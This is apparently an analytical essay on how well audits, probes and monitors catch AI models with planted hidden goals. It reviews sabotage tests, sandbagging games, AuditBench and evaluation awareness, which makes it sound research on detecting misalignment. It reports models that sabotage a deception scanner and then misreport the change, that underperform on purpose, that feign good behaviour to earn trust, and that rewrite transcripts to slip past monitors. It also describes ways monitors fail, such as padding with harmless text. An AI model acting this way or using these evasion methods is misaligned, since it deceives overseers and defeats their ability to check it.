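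The third agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, without being told what to look for, and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten cases, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 35% to 93%. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, adds that the ten targets were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose odd behaviour came from system prompts rather than training. In one of the three misses, the model quietly did poor research, which an observer could mistake for ordinary weakness.

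Anthropic says the agent made the seven catches without human participation. But the researchers had cautioned in July that the agent gets this result by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person must then review. A catch therefore seems to mean that the behaviour appeared somewhere in the transcripts, and an auditor would still have to notice it.

### Models that underperform on purpose

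Some models might hide their abilities rather than their goals. A model that deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities is "sandbagging", and its developer may wrongly conclude it is too weak to be dangerous. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build such models and another try to detect them. The game tested ten detection methods, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*.

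The builders supplied five models, two sandbaggers and three benign ones. The sandbaggers did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. The builders could also give any model a distracting habit, such as switching languages, that did not affect its scores but might cause a false alarm. The investigators received the models and their test results and had to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging on each test.

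The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly using black-box methods and probes. When they were also allowed to fine-tune the models, they classified two correctly. Labelling every model benign would have been correct for three.

These results also imply at least two false alarms on benign models, because four of the first five classifications were wrong and there were only two sandbaggers.

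Black-box methods failed because the sandbaggers imitated weaker models so well that investigators could not distinguish them from honest but less able models by their answers alone. Linear probes, simple classifiers that detect patterns in a model's activations, showed more promise, but the investigators still could not reliably tell the two kinds of model apart. Fine-tuning can recover an ability that a model is hiding, but it can also teach an honest model something new, so an improved score does not prove sandbagging.

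The builders in this game were trying to defeat the investigators. A model that learned to sandbag in ordinary training might imitate less convincingly, and the detection methods would then work better on it than they did here.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help build the next ones. They write research code, generate training data and help assess new models, so they would have many opportunities to sabotage the company. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) cited its pre-release audits as part of the evidence that its models were not sabotaging it.

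In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues reported a test of whether such an audit would catch a saboteur. They ran a lightweight version of the audit on the three saboteurs they had built and on two benign models. They had given all five models extra training in internal company knowledge. One benign model received no further training. They also trained the other on documents derived from Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave.

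The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit. They meant the exercise as a basic test, since an audit that missed these models could hardly be trusted to catch models that tried to evade it.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces an open-source tool whose AI agents test how a model behaves in many scenarios. An internal version of the tool carried out the first part of the search. With the settings of a real pre-release audit, its agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the study who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to label each model as a saboteur or benign.

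Bowman labelled all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

Some of the evidence was blatant. In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur to repair a crashing program that scans AI outputs for signs of deception. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs, so it could no longer detect anything, then reported that it had simplified the program and fixed the crash.

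In another transcript, an employee without the necessary authority demanded that the saboteur release a model externally, and it rightly refused. But its private reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the possibility that refusing would earn trust if the request was a test. An auditor who read only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour.

### How averaging buried the evidence

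The agent on its own would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one that learned from instructions to do as much damage as possible. The agent's report on that model included clear examples of sabotage, and the model's average misconduct scores were plainly higher than those of the benign models. The other two had learned from instructions to sabotage subtly, and neither the reports nor the average scores distinguished them from the benign models.

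Yet the agent's scores and summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage. The agent lost that signal when it combined thousands of them. If 1,990 transcripts score 2 out of 10 for misconduct and ten that contain sabotage score 10, the average is only 2.04. Sorting the transcripts by score would put those ten at the top. Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that scored highly for bizarre behaviour.

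A rise of 0.04 would still be informative if benign models all scored very close to 2, but the two in this test misbehaved erratically and more often than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. One, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman looked for other clear examples of sabotage by the benign models and could not substantiate any, though he said he would have followed up the warning signs in a real audit.

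Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have succeeded alone if the five models had been compared with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored much lower for misconduct than all of them. This success would have been misleading. Two of the three saboteurs had average scores similar to those of the benign models, so a threshold low enough to catch all three would probably have flagged the benign models too.

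The agent's apparent catch rate thus depends heavily on which clean models the researchers choose for comparison. If the clean models had been well behaved, the agent could have scored three out of three without being able to tell sabotage from general bad behaviour. The unusually misaligned benign models made the test harder but also exposed this weakness.

### What three out of three supports

Catching all three saboteurs gives a 95% lower bound of 37% on the catch rate. That bound assumes independent cases, but all three saboteurs started from the same model and were trained to sabotage the same kind of coding work. Two correct verdicts on benign models are even weaker evidence about false alarms, with a 95% upper bound of 78% on the false alarm rate.

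Bowman also knew he was looking for saboteurs, which an auditor of a new model would not know. Five correct labels are less impressive if the auditor knows how many of the models are saboteurs. Someone who knows that exactly three of the five are saboteurs has a one in ten chance of labelling all five correctly by guessing, compared with one in 32 if any number is possible.

The agent had more chances to observe the sabotage because it had spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. Even so, the agent found examples of sabotage from models that flagrantly sabotaged under 1% of responses when the researchers tested them on ordinary users' coding tasks.

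The rarer a behaviour is, the more transcripts an audit needs to find it. Suppose a model commits sabotage in one of every 1,000 relevant conversations, independently each time. An audit with 2,100 such conversations has an 88% chance of seeing at least one example. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance falls to 19%. These chances are lower if many of the conversations give the model no opportunity for sabotage.

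The agent also sometimes obtained incriminating statements from the saboteurs by reading a model's private reasoning or writing the beginning of its answer. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques may work only on models planted by methods like theirs. The statements probably did not decide the result, because Bowman also found explicit acts of sabotage by all three saboteurs.

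A model that did slightly poor work everywhere would present a different problem, because no single transcript would be strong evidence against it. Auditors would have to compare its average performance with what it should be able to achieve, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their agents do this effectively. Average performance may still be the best evidence of frequent, subtle sabotage, even though it hid the rare, flagrant sabotage in this test.

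The study therefore gives good evidence that a person working with this agent can recognise overt saboteurs, but little evidence about models that conceal their sabotage. It also does not support relying on the agent's summary alone.

### Testing the monitors

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview shows how a company uses planted cases in an argument for safety. The assessment covers whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. Audits mainly help answer the first question, while monitors, which are AI systems that read a model's transcripts and flag misconduct, help answer both.

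To estimate the catch rate of a monitor used during reinforcement learning, Anthropic ran a key component of the monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks and on datasets that earlier researchers had used to make models broadly misaligned. The component reliably detected all the misalignment datasets and about 90% of the reward hacks. The hacks it missed included some in which a model completed only the part of a task that the grader would check. Anthropic does not give the number of hacks, so outsiders can't calculate how uncertain the 90% figure is.

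The 90% refers to kinds of hack. Anthropic counted a kind of hack as detected if the monitor flagged it often enough that the company would rate it a severe problem if it appeared in training. A monitor can miss many individual instances and still catch something that a model does thousands of times. It may be much less likely to catch something the model does only once.

Anthropic then made the test harder by taking hacks that the monitor reliably detected and asking Mythos Preview to rewrite the transcripts to look less suspicious. With one attempt at each, the rewriting reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe problem. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold.

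Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor, so a model in training would not get the feedback that made the rewriting effective. That objection is reasonable, but all the hacks in this test were easy for the monitor to catch before they were rewritten. The 40% therefore shows how quickly a high catch rate can fall once a model has feedback on what the monitor flags.

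Other monitors read transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model. The table gives results for the current version of one that reads both the prompts and the answers.

| Material given to the monitor | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Transcripts that people made in an internal exercise | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts selected for reckless behaviour or security risk | 5 of 7 |
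| A set of hard test cases | 87% |
| The same cases after a long harmless transcript | 63% |
| The same cases with long harmless text before and after | 32% |
| The best attack strategy that a human tester found | about 0% |
| Ordinary internal use | 1% |

The human tester worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find the worst weaknesses itself, because it has no information about them and gets no feedback from the monitor. Anthropic also notes that the condition with harmless text on both sides is less like real use, where the monitor reads a long transcript many times as it grows. These points make the lowest figures less alarming, but they don't support using the highest figures as a general catch rate.

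The monitor flagged five of the seven selected internal transcripts (71%) and all the synthetic ones, which gives a rough detectability ratio of 0.71 between natural and planted cases. Because the internal sample is so small, the 95% interval for the 71% rate runs from about 29% to 96%. The internal transcripts also concern recklessness and security risk, so the ratio for scheming could be quite different.

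A second stage removes 95% of the flagged transcripts and sends about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. Anthropic planted the five transcripts from its internal exercise in a day's ordinary traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. That result supports a catch rate of at least 34% for this stage.

The detection rates of successive stages multiply. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful transcripts and the second stage passes on 80% of those, a researcher will see 72% of the harmful transcripts. The share is even lower if the monitor doesn't cover every transcript.

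### The weight of the audit

Anthropic considers three possible explanations when an audit finds no dangerous goals: the model has none, it hid them, or the audit never created the conditions in which they would appear. The company concludes with "moderate confidence" that the first explanation is correct. It uses grades such as "moderate" and "weak" instead of estimating a catch rate and calculating how likely a dangerous model is to pass.

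Anthropic trusts the audit most to detect misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in many situations, because such misalignment has many chances to appear. It relies more on monitoring and on trial use by its own staff to detect misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances. That reliance is reasonable because the most worrying behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview came to light in complex internal use, not in the company's standard evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour alignment review that the company had run before it allowed widespread internal use.

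Anthropic has also tested its auditing in four exercises with planted models. In the most recent, the audit failed to detect a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic says that audits succeeded in all the earlier exercises, but the supporting footnote includes the July 2025 result, in which auditing caught seven of ten models, so the record looks better counted by exercise than by model.

The footnote also describes four models that Anthropic had made subtly misaligned with realistic variants of its normal training. The automated audit rated all four less well aligned than their comparison models. A brief human review found highly concerning deception in all four, but also some concerning behaviour in the four comparison models. Counting any concerning behaviour as a positive result would therefore have produced a false alarm on every comparison model.

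Audits caught 15 of 19 planted models, counting those in the footnote and the recent miss. This is not an estimate of the catch rate of Anthropic's current audit, because the total combines different kinds of tests. Human teams searched in one test and an agent worked alone in another, and the planted models ranged from ones that only followed odd instructions to ones that hid a trained goal.

In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi argues that the miss confirms a model could pass all of Anthropic's evaluations with a fairly simple strategy, if it arrived at one undetected during training. He still accepts Anthropic's view of Mythos Preview's alignment. The two positions are compatible because a planted model can reveal a gap in an audit without making it likely that a particular new model has the problem the audit missed.

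Anthropic relies on Mythos Preview's limited ability to keep secrets to argue that the model did not hide its goals. In one test, an investigating agent could extract a password over a long conversation, although the model had instructions never to reveal it. In another, the model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long written reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic can't rule out that the model did badly on purpose in these tests, though it considers this unlikely. As models get better at keeping secrets, this part of the argument will weaken, and the company will need better evidence that its audits can catch models that hide their goals.

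## How the planting method changes the catch rate

Nobody can yet measure whether planted models are as easy to catch as natural schemers, but researchers can check whether the planting method changes the catch rate. They plant the same behaviour in several ways, run the same search on every version and compare the catch rates. If the rates differ widely, there is no obvious reason to expect a natural schemer to match one version rather than another.

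On *AuditBench*, the set of 56 models with planted behaviours, one AI agent found the same behaviours more than twice as often with some planting methods as with others.

### One behaviour, four constructions

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours both by transcript distillation and by synthetic document fine-tuning. They then trained one copy of each model not to confess using supervised fine-tuning and another using KTO, which gave four groups of 14 models. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. One set allowed only ordinary conversation, and each of the others added a tool, such as a way to read the model's activations.

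In the latest version of the *AuditBench* paper, the agent did best with models that learned from documents and then had supervised training against confession, succeeding on 51.3% of attempts, averaged across tools. It did worst with models that learned from transcripts and then had KTO, succeeding on 22.2%. Each average covers more than 2,500 investigations but only 14 behaviours. All four training combinations used the same behaviours, so the choice of behaviours can't explain the gap.

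Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.43. An organiser who calibrated on the easiest models when the real cases were like the hardest ones would therefore assume a detectability ratio of 1 when it was really 0.43. An overall average hides this difference. When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they reported that the agent succeeded about 37% of the time with conversation alone, a figure that combines all four constructions.

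Part of the gap comes from how readily the models confess. According to the March announcement, before any training against confession, document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively. But document-trained models remained easier to audit even when they had almost stopped confessing, so something else must also have helped auditors catch them.

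One likely cause is the form of the training data. Document-trained models learned their behaviour by predicting ordinary text, and one of the most effective tools against them works by having the model continue text outside any conversation. The model may then produce text resembling the documents it learned from. A model whose scheming arose naturally may have no such documents to recover, just as it may have no equivalent of the training documents in Anthropic's auditing game.

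Another tool has the model write the user's side of the conversation. One planted behaviour, "contextual optimism", is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found it in ordinary conversation. When the agent had the model invent users, many of them claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated people from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both of which had supervised training against confessing. The tool worked because the training data had connected the behaviour to a particular kind of user. It might do much worse on a model that had come to favour its developer's staff without seeing such examples.

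*AuditBench* contains no clean models, so none of these rates has a matching false alarm rate. The agent's instructions encourage it to submit close to the maximum of ten guesses if the evidence supports that many, so it would probably report several hidden behaviours in a clean model too.

### Why a tool can help on one model and hurt on another

On the hardest models, nine of the twelve additional tools each lowered the agent's success rate compared with conversation alone. The best tool raised it by only 2.1 percentage points. The agent could have ignored unhelpful tools, but its time was limited, and reading a tool's output left less time for questioning the model.

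Suppose the agent exposes 40% of the easy models and 24% of the hard ones through conversation alone, and that using a tool takes enough time to reduce those figures to 30% and 18%. If the tool independently exposes 60% of the easy models, the combined rate on them rises to 72%. If it exposes only 2% of the hard ones, the combined rate on them falls to about 20%. The time spent on the tool reduces the catch rate from conversation by a quarter in both groups, but the tool finds enough to make up for that loss only in the easy group.

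A tool can also mislead the agent. When the agent could read summaries of tests by Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual. In half of these runs, it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as the idea that the model wanted to preserve itself, which the agent hardly ever considered otherwise. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that most of Petri's standard scenarios look for opportunities for sabotage, but few of the planted behaviours involve it.

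Steering a model towards honesty, by altering its activations as it answers, often made it admit to misbehaviour that it did not show, and the agent spent time investigating these false confessions. Even on the easiest models, the Petri summaries lowered the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

Good tools don't always help, because the agent may not use them well. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The researchers got much better results when they had another model write a large and varied set of prompts and return all the answers at once. In another case, the agent investigated a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems. A tool that reads features in the model's activations pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed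 the behaviour.

The same tools can help much more with other models. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws, and had received supervised training not to confess this. With conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in one run out of 16. The feature-reading tool raised that to eight, and the automated version of text completion raised it to 15. An auditor who chose tools based on this case alone would choose several that don't improve detection on the hardest models, or that reduce it.

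### Holding the strength of the behaviour equal

*AuditBench* did not make the planted behaviour equally strong in every model, which could explain why catch rates differ between planting methods. An auditor will notice flattery sooner in a model that flatters users in eight answers out of ten than in one that does so in two out of ten. One method could therefore have a higher catch rate just because it planted more of the behaviour. If so, a builder could remove the difference by training the model with the weaker behaviour for longer.

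Szablewski and colleagues removed most of this difference in their study of models with harmless quirks about Italian food, submarines and cakes. The current version has 61 such models, which they made from two small language models with about a billion weights each, using seven training methods. One, integrated training, mixes the quirk into the model's original post-training. The other six add a separate stage at the end, using preference pairs, transcripts or documents, each with and without unrelated data mixed in.

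The researchers adjusted the length and speed of training until all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. Among the models based on OLMo 2, the submarine models in the main comparison mentioned submarines in about 75% to 81% of answers on military topics, compared with 21% for the original model. The cake models gave false baking advice in about 23% to 31% of relevant answers, and the food models favoured Italian dishes in about 9% to 15%, compared with about 3% for the original model in both cases. They also excluded two submarine models that an investigator could identify from ordinary answers alone. Any large remaining difference between methods was therefore unlikely to come from how often the quirk appeared.

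The researchers then searched the models' activations, mainly with an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. They ran the model with the planted quirk and a reference model without it on the same 20 unrelated prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other and gave the oracle the difference. Another language model, which had not been told about the quirk, used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the training had changed.

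With this tool, the integrated models were usually the hardest to read, with the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk on both base models. The same was true when the researchers used the activation difference to steer the model's answers. On average, the guesses were right 10.8% of the time for integrated models, compared with 41.1% for all the trained models together. However, the integrated Italian-food model was not among the hardest to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into the words they make more likely. The order of the other methods changed from one quirk to the next, and sometimes from one base model to the other.

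Which of the two submarine models looks easier to audit can depend on the layer researchers examine. The logit lens score is the average share of probability that falls on words related to the quirk. In the last layer, it was about 69% for the model trained only on transcripts of the quirk and 3.4% for the integrated model, even though the integrated model mentioned submarines slightly more often in its answers. One layer earlier, the scores were 0.3% and 1.2%, which made the integrated model look easier to audit. These scores are small, and noise may account for some of the reversal.

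The source of the training examples also mattered. The researchers trained a second set of submarine models on examples that a language model had written from scratch, instead of examples adapted from an existing dataset. The new models showed the quirk about as often, but they were harder to read with every tool. Shuffling the order of the training examples made little difference, which suggests that the gaps between methods are not just due to chance in training. However, the researchers had the resources to test shuffling only on the cake models, most of which were hard to read anyway.

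In the same study, Szablewski and colleagues found a way to make planted quirks much harder to detect. They had planted models answer prompts, then trained a different base model to imitate the answers. They made 96 of these "students", including a few that learned from models acting on instructions. For students of trained models, the activation oracle's success rate fell to 16.3%, although these students showed the quirks about as strongly as their teachers. The rate was only 6.0% for students of models that had learned from preference pairs in a separate stage. This was lower than the rate for the integrated models, and making these students took a fraction of the resources.

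The researchers suggest that ordinary planting data have an unnatural style, which the first model picks up along with the quirk. A student learns the quirk only from its teacher's normal answers, so it may not pick up that style. If they are right, much of the 41.1% came from the tool recognising odd training data. However, the study planted a taste for Italian food in a very small model, which is very different from scheming. It is therefore better evidence that planting methods matter than of how much they would matter for a dangerous goal.

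### The traces that narrow training leaves

Narrow fine-tuning trains a model on a large amount of data about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can leave traces in the model's activations even when it processes unrelated text. The study examined 33 planted models made from seven base models, the largest with 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, others had learned to give bad advice or to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

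They gave each planted model and its original the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated text. For each of the first five positions in the text, they calculated

average difference = average of (planted model's activation − original model's activation).

When the researchers translated this average into words, the words often named the planted subject directly, such as "Culinary" for a model with false beliefs about cakes. If training had affected only the model's behaviour on that subject, the average should have contained little about it.

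The researchers also magnified the difference and added it back while the planted model was answering. One model had learned to give risky financial advice. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to promote high-growth stocks. They could tell from this what the training was about, without seeing the training data or asking about money.

Minder and colleagues tested how useful these traces were by giving them to an AI agent and comparing it with agents that could only talk to the models. The agent with the traces did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. An auditor with this tool could have a very high catch rate on such models, but that rate would be weak evidence of how well the auditor would do on a model whose training left no such trace.

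The researchers attribute this to training examples that are too alike. If every example concerns cakes, the model can do slightly better by favouring cakes whatever it is reading. The researchers tested this by removing the constant difference from the activations. The models then did worse on their planting data and better on unrelated text, as expected if they had overfitted to the subject. Ordinary post-training covers a vast range of subjects, so a goal that developed during it might not come with a constant bias towards any one subject.

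The method also needs the original model for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues measured how much this helps by applying the logit lens to planted models without it. For the submarine model, the score in the same layer fell from 69% to about 0.001%. In a planted model, the planted behaviour is most of what changed from the original. A developer auditing its own new model may have an earlier version to compare it with, but the difference would include everything the model had learned since, and a hidden goal might be a very small part of that.

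### Conflicting evidence on dilution

If the traces come from training examples that are all alike, mixing in unrelated examples should weaken them. Minder and colleagues found that adding ordinary pretraining text to the planting data mostly removed the traces, although in some cases the model then learned the planted behaviour less well. According to Szablewski and colleagues' summary of that result, as little as one unrelated example for every ten planted ones was enough to make the models reliably harder to read.

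Their own experiment did not confirm it. They used a much stronger mixture, with one unrelated example for every planted one, and compared eight pairs of models using the activation oracle. Dilution made the model substantially harder to read in two pairs and substantially easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. With the logit lens, diluted models showed a moderate tendency towards lower scores, but many of the results were too weak to distinguish from noise.

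The conflict may come partly from how Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of the quirk across models. If dilution makes a model learn its quirk less well, the weaker quirk may leave a weaker trace. To control for this, they adjusted the training until the diluted and undiluted models showed the quirk about equally often, which sometimes took many more examples. When they used preference pairs to plant the false cake beliefs in an OLMo model, the diluted version took 13,504 examples, half of them about cakes, and the undiluted version took 2,688. The diluted model therefore saw about two and a half times as many cake examples, which could have restored some of the trace that dilution removed.

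This doesn't explain every pair, since some diluted models needed fewer planted examples than their undiluted counterparts. The two studies also used different tools and mostly different models. About 36% of the dataset that Szablewski and colleagues used for dilution was duplicates, so their unrelated examples were less varied than they intended. An experiment that diluted the same models at several ratios, with and without matching the strength of the quirk, could show which of these differences matters. Until then, a builder can't assume that diluting a model makes it a harder test.

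### Damage that gives the model away

Planting a behaviour can also change a model in unrelated ways. Earlier checks on other planted models found that some had become noticeably worse at conversation. *AuditBench* tested three document-trained models for such damage after correcting the fault that had made some models write the user's next message. On four instruction-following tests, the three models retained an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance.

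Compared with the original model, the planted models still behaved oddly in several ways. They sometimes made up facts, such as the number of weights in PRISM-4, the fictional model they were playing. They also went off topic and occasionally answered an innocent question with inappropriate content. The researchers regard these as normal side effects of narrow fine-tuning on a fairly small model.

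Such damage can raise or lower the catch rate. An auditor asked to pick out the planted models from a mixed batch could look for the clumsy ones without learning anything about their goals. The measured rate would then overstate how often the auditor would catch a natural schemer with no such damage. But an agent that has to name the hidden behaviour, as in *AuditBench*, may use up time and several of its guesses on the side effects, which lowers the rate.

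If planting damages a model and the organiser compares it with an untouched original, a search that detects only the damage could get a perfect score. Clean models help with this problem only if they have been through similar training. Giving some of them an equal amount of harmless fine-tuning would make the damage less useful as a clue. Treutlein and colleagues did something similar in their sabotage test, where they gave the benign models the same training in company knowledge as the saboteurs.

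### Models that lie and models that believe

The planting method can also determine whether a model is lying at all. Training a model on transcripts in which it denies its behaviour teaches it to say something false about itself. Training it on synthetic documents can instead change what it treats as true. A model that learns from such documents that cakes bake at 450°F will recommend that temperature. If it treats the claim as true, its activations may show no conflict between what it says and what it believes.

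This matters for probes, which look for patterns in activations. A probe that has learned to detect lying could do well on planted liars but badly on a model that sincerely believes a harmful aim is right, because such a model can pursue the aim without saying anything it believes is false. Both models might do the same harm. If the second model is scheming, it must still hide its aim from its developers, so the probe may be more likely to catch it when an auditor asks about the aim directly than when it is acting on the aim. An organiser who planted only liars could not learn how far the probe's catch rate falls on models that sincerely believe in their aims.

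### One search result, read four ways

The choice of planted models can considerably change what a search result means. Suppose a search of a large batch of models finds ten real schemers with no false alarms. Suppose also that a developer runs the same search on one new model, which it thinks has a 10% chance of scheming, and finds nothing. The table applies the earlier formulas to both results, using the *AuditBench* agent's rates on its easiest and hardest models and the activation oracle's rates on two groups of small models.

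| Search and planted models used to calibrate it | Catch rate | Schemers missed in the batch | Chance that the new model schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, easiest construction | 51.3% | 9 | 5.1% |
| Agent, hardest construction | 22.2% | 35 | 8.0% |
| Activation oracle, average of all trained models | 41.1% | 14 | 6.1% |
| Activation oracle, students of integrated models | 4.8% | 198 | 9.6% |

The searches found the same things in every row, but with the agent, the estimated number of missed schemers nearly quadruples from the easiest construction to the hardest. With the activation oracle, it rises from 14 to 198, and at the lower catch rate a clean result gives the developer almost no information.

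The lower rate in each pair is the more cautious one to use, but it is not a lower limit. The students of integrated models were the hardest for the oracle only among the groups researchers built, and a natural schemer could be harder than any of them or easier than all of them. Averaging the constructions would not solve this. *AuditBench* has equal numbers of each because it planted every behaviour in all four ways, and those proportions do not reflect how schemers might arise in ordinary training.

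## Reasons naturally arising scheming may be harder or easier to catch

Researchers don't have enough confirmed natural schemers to measure the detectability ratio, r, so they can only argue about how natural and planted schemers would differ. By some arguments, r is below 1, meaning natural schemers are harder to catch than planted ones. By others, it is above 1.

### Schemers that have already passed tests

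The main argument for a ratio below 1 looks at what happens before the final audit. It has three premises:

1. Developers test a model repeatedly during training and try to remove any misconduct they find.
2. The tests catch some schemers much more often than others.
3. The final audit resembles the earlier tests.

If these conditions hold, most schemers that reach the final audit are the kind it tends to miss. A planted model that goes straight to the final audit has not been selected in this way.

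Suppose there are 100 schemers. Half are easy to catch, and each round of testing exposes 90% of them. The other half are hard to catch, and each round exposes only 10%. An audit of all 100 would catch 50. If the developers first run one similar round and discard the models it exposes, five easy schemers and 45 hard ones remain, and the audit catches nine of those 50, or 18%. Organisers who calibrated with planted models, half easy and half hard to catch, would have expected 50%, so r is 0.36. Similarly, if a single model has passed one round and is a schemer, the chance that it is hard to catch has risen from 50% to 90%.

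One critic made a version of this argument against Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4. As the critic read it, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training, used the results to guide further training, and released a version that passed most of them. This procedure guarantees a pass, so the pass is weak evidence of safety. A deceptive model that recognised the tests would pass, and so would a model that had learned to behave well only in the cases Anthropic tested. Even without training against the tests, a developer who releases the first snapshot that passes may have picked one that passed by chance. The critic wanted developers to reserve some tests for the final model.

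An author of the assessment replied that the team had mostly searched for new inputs that would make the model misbehave, instead of reusing a fixed set of tests, and had done little about some of the bad behaviour it found. For example, it did not train the model specifically against blackmail, because it did not understand the cause and considered a narrow fix unacceptable. This weakens the premise that developers remove what they find. But the author conceded that adaptive searching only postpones the problem, because a team that keeps training until its best search finds nothing has still tuned the model against that search.

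A second author argued that a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some stage, since the team had examined early snapshots and similar past models. This is the better reply because it counts those earlier checks as part of the search. A schemer must pass every test from the moment it acquires its goal, so the whole process may catch most schemers even if the final audit catches few of the survivors. To measure the whole process, organisers would have to plant a goal early in training, send the model through all the later tests, and check that the developers treated an early slip as a warning and did not simply train it away.

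### Goals that develop with the rest of the model

A goal that arises naturally would develop along with everything else a model learns, so it may lack the readable traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves. If so, methods that read activations should do worse on natural schemers than on planted ones.

Planting a goal clumsily can apparently obscure it as well as expose it, so a model without the damage this causes might be easier to read. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the small models with quirks about submarines, cakes and Italian food. The logit lens, which translates activations into words, revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). They also retrained 80 of the car-buying models using preference pairs, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most.

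This reply is limited because it concerns one tool and the 19 models share only three quirks. A planted model can also stay close to its original without resembling a model whose goal arose in ordinary training.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness would lower r if natural schemers behaved well whenever they recognised a test and planted models did not. In a large audit, the effect would be small unless the schemer recognised nearly all the tests. Suppose an audit contains 2,000 conversations, and a schemer misbehaves in 1% of those it takes to be real. If it recognises 90% of the conversations as tests, it takes 200 to be real and has an 87% chance of misbehaving at least once. If it recognises 99.5%, it takes only ten to be real, and the chance falls to 10%. A planted model that recognised none would almost certainly misbehave at least once, so r would be about 0.87 in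 the first case and 0.10 in the second, assuming that the auditor notices any misconduct.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests when asked. It showed them 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and scored each model by AUROC, which here is the chance that the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

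These scores are well below near-perfect recognition, but a schemer does not need to sort conversations accurately. It can behave well whenever it has any doubt, though it will then miss some real opportunities. The scores also depend on the choice of transcripts. About 11% of the variation in the models' judgements of real conversations came from which model had written the replies, and all the judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's replies as the most like real use.

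A model can recognise a test when asked about it without mentioning it unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two Claude models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who counted only these mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

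*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar mismatch in six open models. A simple probe of the activations could distinguish test prompts from real conversations in every model, with a best AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The probe may have partly detected differences in subject and style between the benchmarks and ordinary chats.

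Heidari and colleagues followed two models through training and found that both had an internal distinction between tests and real use before they became assistants. Nobody had planted this distinction, and it grew clearer with fine-tuning. Builders who start from such models therefore get planted models that can already tell some tests from real use, but these models may lack a schemer's reason to act on the difference.

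Some evidence suggests that models act on the awareness that they are being tested. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that explicit reasoning about being in a test can reduce a model's covert actions, and that removing this reasoning can increase them. Li and colleagues point out that awareness could also make a model behave worse, if the model decides that actions in a simulation have no consequences. An audit would then raise false alarms about models that are harmless in real use.

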